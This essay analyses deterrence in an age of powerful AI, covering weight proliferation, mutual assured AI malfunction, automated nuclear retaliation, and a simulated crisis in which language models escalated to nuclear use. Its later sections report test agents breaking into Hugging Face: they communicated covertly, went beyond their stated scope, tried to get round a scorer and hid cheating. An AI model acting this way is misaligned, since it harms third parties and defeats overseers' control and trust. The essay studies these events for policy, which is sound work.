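The hope that wide access to powerful AI would keep everyone in check resembles one side of a long scholarly debate about nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that their gradual spread might help to keep the peace. But he was writing about governments, which have territory that others can threaten.

A copy of a powerful model is also a poor means of retaliation. Someone who falls ill from an engineered virus gains nothing by making a second virus, and the victim of a cyberattack first has to identify the attacker. Governments can already punish attackers with police, sanctions and armies. Publishing the weights adds little to those punishments and makes attacks more likely to succeed. Models may help investigators trace an attack, but investigators can use a model without its weights being public.

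The number of holders matters too. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, even under threat of retaliation. The chance that at least one holder uses it that year is 0.09% with nine holders, the number of states with nuclear weapons, and 63% with 10,000 holders.

Wide access can still help defenders repair their software, but this is deterrence by denial, which discourages attacks by making them less likely to succeed rather than by threatening retaliation. Between states, nuclear weapons may remain the main deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney think a country behind in AI could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible ability to retaliate.

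### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence designed for states. They argue that a state with a superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, or might lose control of the system, which could endanger everyone. Both possibilities threaten rival states, so the three writers expect those states to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state knows this, none should dare to try. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

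The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage it, for example by degrading a training run.
3. The rival openly attacks it with cyberweapons.
4. The rival attacks the data centres physically.
5. The rival attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A gradual approach gives the other side a chance to back down. David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that it also suits a saboteur who doesn't know which measures will work. Sabotaging the project itself is denial, because it makes the bid for superintelligence likely to fail, while the last step adds punishment.

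MAIM and the nuclear standoff meet the five conditions in different ways:

| Condition | Nuclear standoff | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the offender | A missile launch is usually easy to trace | The owner of a large AI project is usually known, though a secret project may not be |
| Something valued within reach | Cities and armies | Data centres, chip supplies and the project itself |
| Ability to respond | Submarines and silos survive a first strike | Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds |
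| Credibility | Huge arsenals stand behind the threat | Doubtful, since the victim may have nuclear weapons |
| Clear line | A nuclear attack | Disputed |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by how well it matches the nuclear standoff. MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation after an attack, and the paper compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. It also argues that MAIM only has to hold off a destabilising bid for some years, rather than generations, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

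In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND project, Mazarr considers the difference more serious. The Cold War did not become open war because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it. MAIM reverses this by making each side's safety depend on its ability to strike first. The long nuclear peace is therefore little evidence that MAIM would work, despite the similar names.

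MAIM is meant to deter states, not terrorists. It requires a large project to sabotage and a government with something to lose, while a small group with a downloaded model may have only one rented server. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore pairs MAIM with non-proliferation aimed at rogue actors, which includes keeping advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from them. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work, but they also support non-proliferation. The case for keeping weights from small groups does not depend on whether states can deter one another.

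The two parts of the strategy may conflict over how well to guard the weights. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing a rival's weights is arguably sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Security that stops criminals would fit both aims. But a completely isolated facility, as RAND describes for its highest security level, would also keep out the spies and saboteurs MAIM depends on.

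### Seeing the project and drawing the line

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, even though they had good reason to watch Chinese AI closely. American intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some spread over several sites. They might also mistake preparations for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence.

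False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of them a real bid for dominance. If intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of detecting the real one and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, they should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. False alarms also weaken the assurance that deterrence needs, because a state that restrains itself might be sabotaged anyway.

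Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that threats of sabotage would at least give states a reason to accept inspections and other checks. Abecassis had called the same argument circular when it appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat is already credible. A government might avoid this problem by demanding access to any very large data centre without knowing what happens inside. It would then have to be willing to attack a data centre because of its size, even though the data centre could be harmless.

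Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear threshold for an attack. AI research advances in many small steps, so a state could approach superintelligence without taking any one step that obviously justified an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. The main threshold Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously, with each generation designing the next.

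This line is clearer than terms such as "human-level AI", but it comes late. Abecassis worries that rivals might not have time to detect a recursion and respond before it produced something dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. The line would also be approached gradually, so a rival would have to judge from outside when extensive automation had become full automation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of the process.

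Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws against "unreasonable" behaviour also deter people without setting a precise limit. The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas the automation of a rival's laboratory might become public only long afterwards. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor such a line much more easily, but it would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

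### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. Physical attacks have similar limits. If a strike had an independent 80% chance of disabling each of ten data centres, it would disable eight on average but have only an 11% chance of disabling all ten.

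Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable enough for the threat of sabotage to deter states. Data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily hide them underground, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is poor. Fixing all this would take time and money that a state needed for the race. Some months earlier, Wildeford and Delaney had pointed out that future projects might be more dispersed or better protected. Both views may be right at different times, since better algorithms would let a smaller, less conspicuous project do the same work.

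Whether a delay is enough to deter a state depends on what the state loses by trying. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr of RAND objected that a state that gives up its project and a state that loses it to sabotage end up in much the same position. If the main extra cost of trying is the money wasted, the state should try whenever:

**chance of success despite sabotage × gain > cost of the project**

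If the gain is worth 1,000 and the project costs 50, sabotage deters the first state only if it pushes the chance of success below 5%. If the gain is worth 10,000, the chance has to fall below 0.5%. So the more decisive superintelligence seems, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. Threatening wider attacks with an expected loss of 200 would raise the 5% threshold to 25%, but this brings back deterrence by punishment, along with the danger of a much larger war.

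Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. If rivals make their strongest threats against the riskiest methods, the state may choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to protection, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. These would be real benefits, but they fall short of the standoff the name suggests, in which no state dares to try.

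Attribution causes a further difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim can't tell who carried out the sabotage. This is true when the aim is only to stop a training run, since an anonymous attack can still ruin it. But they also want the early steps to communicate growing alarm, and a secret attack that looks like a technical fault can't do that. A saboteur who wants to send a warning therefore has to give up some of the protection of secrecy.

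Abecassis took part in tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued, but more slowly. The sample is small and the players risked nothing, but the result is consistent with the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides may feel freer to fight at lower levels when they are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. In *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita includes this paradox among the central ideas of deterrence theory. For AI, the paradox might mean years of covert sabotage that neither stops the race nor leads to open war.

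### Escalation and the pressure to strike first

More serious sabotage might lead to nuclear war. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack would be risky, because an American policy review in 2018 raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation if the damage were severe enough. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if such a threat deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on data centres, which would make MAIM less credible.

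Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinions about what counts as aggression to change as governments understand the stakes. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that still looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take the same risk if its rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat of war may therefore become credible only when little time is left.

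Fear of sabotage could also cause the first strike. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side thinks its rival will attack if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why nuclear weapons are less prone to this. A state gains from a nuclear first strike only if the prize is worth more than:

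**V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π**

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the strike. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize would have to be worth more than 122 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, and more than 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. Weapons that can survive a first strike lower π, which makes waiting the better choice.

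In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is much less safe. The follower has no second strike and ends up with almost nothing if the leader builds a controllable superintelligence, and it shares the disaster if the leader loses control. This result depends on the winner dominating completely. If nuclear submarines could still threaten the winner, the follower would keep a second strike and could safely wait longer.

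Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest version, a one-off prisoner's dilemma, cooperation brings both countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. Root's result supports the claim that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other, but not the hope that this will keep them at peace. The prospects improve when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and misaligned AI, which could give them a reason to cooperate on non-proliferation.

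### Proposals that rely on resilience

Recent RAND proposals would base stability on the ability to survive an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy would not slow the development of AI. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, avoid falling far behind in AI, and protect its infrastructure against attacks of all kinds.

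Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If AI improves quickly at programming but slowly at biology or strategy, no country gains complete dominance at a single moment, and rivals have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. A sudden jump would make resilience less reliable, but it would also weaken MAIM, because rivals would have less time to notice the project and stop it. MAIM is best suited to a jump that is large enough to justify sabotage but takes several months.

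A government that can't tell which of these futures to expect has a difficult choice, because the two strategies call for opposite policies on AI infrastructure. Mazarr recommends concealing, dispersing and hardening it so that nobody can gain from a first strike. Under MAIM, these are the measures most likely to alarm a rival. These measures also do nothing to prevent a country from losing control of its own system, which is why Rendall and colleagues prioritize safety work and cooperation with China over winning the race. They see little sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American policy could provoke it to start.

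The choice of strategy matters less for defence against small groups. Secure software, protected power grids and good preparation for epidemics would make these groups less likely to succeed under either strategy, and a rival government has little reason to see such measures as a threat.

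## What changes when no human decides to attack

Deterrence works only if someone can weigh a threat and decide not to attack. That person may be a head of government, a gang leader or the financier of a terrorist plot. AI can partly or wholly remove them from the decision in three ways, which people often confuse.

| | A human orders an attack and AI carries it out | A human delegates the decision in advance | An AI system does harm nobody ordered |
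|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A gang sends AI agents into a hospital's network | A government sets missiles to launch if sensors detect an attack | Agents break into another company's systems during a test |
| Who could respond to a threat | The person who gives the order | The person who switches the system on, but only beforehand | At most the owner, who chooses how much care to take |
| Weakest condition of deterrence | Identifying the attacker | Belief in the threat, and a clear line, once the system is on | Nearly all of them, because there is no attacker |

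Deterrence changes least when a human still orders the attack. A general who sends drones has as much to lose as one who sends bombers. But an attacker who uses AI agents instead of staff needs fewer accomplices, and accomplices are often the people whom threats can deter. They may also refuse to help or go to the police. Until someone removes its training, a model trained to refuse harmful requests can partly replace the check that human accomplices provide.

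### Handing the decision to a machine

Automatic retaliation makes a nuclear threat easier to believe, because nobody has to choose to carry it out after an attack. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn thought this "doomsday machine" might deter better than any real arsenal, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill everyone and no human could step in to prevent it.

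The Soviet Union later built something much less automatic, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a system that used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

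The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, which made it an odd deterrent, since a threat can't deter people who don't know about it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said one purpose was to calm the country's own leaders. If they knew retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait for proof instead of launching on a doubtful warning. Some automation can therefore make a mistaken launch less likely.

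An alarm on 26 September 1983 shows the case for waiting. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

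Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war may be overstated. The danger would have come from a system that launched on the satellites' report alone. Perimeter, which entered service later, would not have reacted to the alarm, because it detected explosions, not missiles in flight.

Suppose a state faces a 0.2% chance of nuclear attack each year, and automatic retaliation would halve it. A 0.1% yearly chance of the system launching by mistake would cancel that gain, and the chance of a mistaken launch over forty years would be about 4%. If the rival automates too, a mistake by either side could set off both arsenals before anyone can explain the error.

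The benefit may also be smaller than this. In the invented example given earlier for the deterrence inequality, a state expected to lose 720 by attacking and to gain 50. Making retaliation certain would raise the expected loss to 900, but the state had already decided not to attack. Automation helps most with threats that people would otherwise doubt, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over someone else's territory.

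Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public responded to an automated nuclear threat. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. All three experiments gave some evidence that an automated threat was more believable or more effective than one that humans would carry out, though the results were inconsistent. The public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the members of Parliament did not. Answering a survey is very different from facing a real crisis, but the results suggest why a government might be tempted to automate its nuclear threats.

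Automating a threat makes it both more credible and more dangerous because it raises the risk of a disaster that no one chooses. Schelling compared nuclear brinkmanship to two climbers roped together. A threat to jump is hard to believe, but a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a shared fall more likely, and the other may give in. Delegating launch authority to people also raises the risk, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. But an officer can still doubt a warning of attack, as Petrov did.

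At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not set up inspections or define human control. It seems to allow an AI system to identify incoming missiles and recommend a response, which a president would have a few minutes to accept or refuse.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

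It is hard to test how a model would advise that president. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

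In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Alerts and demonstrations counted only as nuclear signalling. "Tactical use" began higher on the scale, and at least one side reached it in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

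| Model | Games in which it reached tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war.

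The 95% figure may overstate how often models used tactical nuclear weapons. The scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use, so a model that went straight to the threat would apparently count as having used them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the same result as models "threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios", which is a weaker claim.

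The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The text given to the models described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. No humans played the same games for comparison. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

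Comparisons within the study are more useful. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole change, but a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. Threats also worked badly. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent moved to a less extreme action only 25% of the time. No player used any of the eight options that involved a concession in any of the 21 games.

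If real advisers behaved like this, a threat meant to make a rival back down might provoke a stronger response. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use such models to support decisions.

### The objection that humans remain the danger

P. W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, thinks research on machines launching nuclear weapons is a distraction. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian leaders would be the least willing. American law also calls for a human in the loop. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.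 Armies want AI for finding moving targets, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

Singer expects AI to make war more likely through human choices. Fear of falling behind could drive an arms race. Faked images, faulty analysis and overconfidence about how well new weapons work could mislead leaders. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which depend on AI-enabled guidance, could cut the time to decide on a response from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

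This is a convincing reason not to treat Payne's games as a forecast, but a less convincing reason to stop worrying about delegation. A leader with only a few minutes to decide has more reason to prepare an automatic response, and even the Soviet government, which took control seriously, built a partly automatic system called Perimeter. Some American scholars have proposed a similar system for the United States. A leader can also keep the final decision while relying heavily on a machine to interpret what is happening.

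Singer's argument also assumes that AI gets power only when a leader grants it. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without anyone giving them permission.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

To test how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a practice target. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who made the estimate of bioterrorism deaths discussed earlier. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

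About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way, although the test's designers had not intended this. Agents had found the answers by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the scorer worked. According to METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 were mainly looking for this information, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's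 scorer did not make the check they were trying to get round, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to a particular flaw in the practice target, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. Some took assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. METR found one agent that refused to take part and a few that considered alerting a human, but none that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

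The counts are probably more reliable than the account of motives. METR had too much material to read, so it left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and those copies made errors. But OpenAI's investigation also concluded that attempts to cheat on the test were a main cause.

### Whom a threat could have deterred

Hugging Face could not have threatened the attacker, because it did not know who the attacker was. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. While the attack was under way, OpenAI did not know that its agents needed to be stopped.

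The agents had little to lose except their test results. They expected to be disqualified for cheating, and many responded by looking for ways to hide it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. This one case can't show that penalties never work on AI agents, but it suggests that an agent may learn to hide its behaviour if it expects to avoid the penalty.

Denial would have been more useful. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The company had reduced its safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do.

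A similar accident between states could be much worse. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese military network, China might reasonably see an American attack and retaliate, even though the American government hadn't ordered it and perhaps didn't know about it. A denial from Washington would be hard to believe, because a guilty government would also deny it. Even a clear red line would not help, because a government can't stop its companies' software from crossing the line if it doesn't know this is happening. Under MAIM, states already expect secret sabotage of their AI projects, so they would be even more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

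### Careful developers as a source of risk

One premise of the argument for controlling weights is that a control would keep them away from the feared actor. That premise may not hold if a model can cause harm without a malicious holder, because no control can keep a model from the company that trains it. OpenAI had not published the research model or lost it to a thief, so even perfect security against theft would not have prevented the attack.

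RAND's tiers measure attackers' resources, which are also a poor guide here. The relevant facts in July were what the models could do, how long they could run, and how well OpenAI contained and monitored them. Resources still matter in that the operator with the most computing power can run the most agents.

The earlier formula for added risk counted only people who try to attack. Accidents need a separate term:

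**Accident risk = number of operators × large runs per operator × chance that a run causes harm × harm per accident**

Suppose three leading developers each carry out 10,000 large runs a year, and one run in 100,000 causes serious harm, for an average of 0.3 accidents a year. Suppose also that publishing the weights adds 2,000 less careful operators, who each carry out 100 runs a year and cause serious harm in one run in 20,000, for an average of 10 accidents a year. If each of these accidents did only a fiftieth as much damage as a developer's, because the operators have fewer chips and older models, together they would do as much damage as 0.2 developer accidents a year, which is less than the developers' 0.3. These figures are invented, but they show that the leading developers could be the larger danger even if they are much more careful.

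Keeping weights closed can still help by limiting the number of operators. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved, which no developer can do once a model's weights are published. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

Secrecy also makes faults harder for outsiders to find. METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed. It could not run the main model itself, and it had to let the company remove confidential details from the report. A government could reduce this problem by requiring developers of closed models to allow independent investigations.

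Rules to address accidents would mostly govern how developers run their models, such as how well a test must be isolated from the internet, who monitors it, and when someone must stop it. They would also cover models that the public never sees, which a requirement to test only before release would miss.

### Holding the owner liable

One reply is that agents have owners, who can be sued, fined or embarrassed. Even if nobody decided to attack Hugging Face, people at OpenAI decided how to run the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI restarted the tests after a partial repair.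 The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to get such warnings to the right people.

OpenAI had something to lose. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the episode was costing the company millions. OpenAI also delayed some of its training, tightened its test environments and put more computing power into monitoring. It says it made these changes partly because of the abilities of its next model, so the costs of the incident may not be the only reason. Still, the changes are what one would hope to see if owners can learn to be careful.

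This brings deterrence by punishment back, but the forbidden act is now carelessness. A company that thinks only of its own costs will pay for a precaution when:

**cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of an accident × chance of having to pay × damages**

Suppose $20 million of monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so it is worth its cost. But if victims can make the company pay only 40% of the time, the company saves only $16 million in expected damages and does better to skip the monitoring. Courts could correct this by awarding higher damages, and regulators could require the monitoring.

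Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI could do far more damage than any company is worth. Executives already want to avoid dying in such an accident, and liability would add little to that motive. Strict rules set in advance are more useful against accidents of that size.

Punishment can also discourage honesty. METR acknowledges that it worried about making developers less willing to invite outside investigators after an incident, and that this affected some of its decisions about the report. A law could reduce the problem by punishing concealment more heavily than promptly reported accidents.

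The owner's resources matter here, although the attacker's resources seemed to matter less for accidents. A large developer has money, a reputation and offices that a court can reach. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server may have none of these, and so has less to fear from a lawsuit. A government could require operators of powerful models to carry insurance, but it would first have to know who they are.
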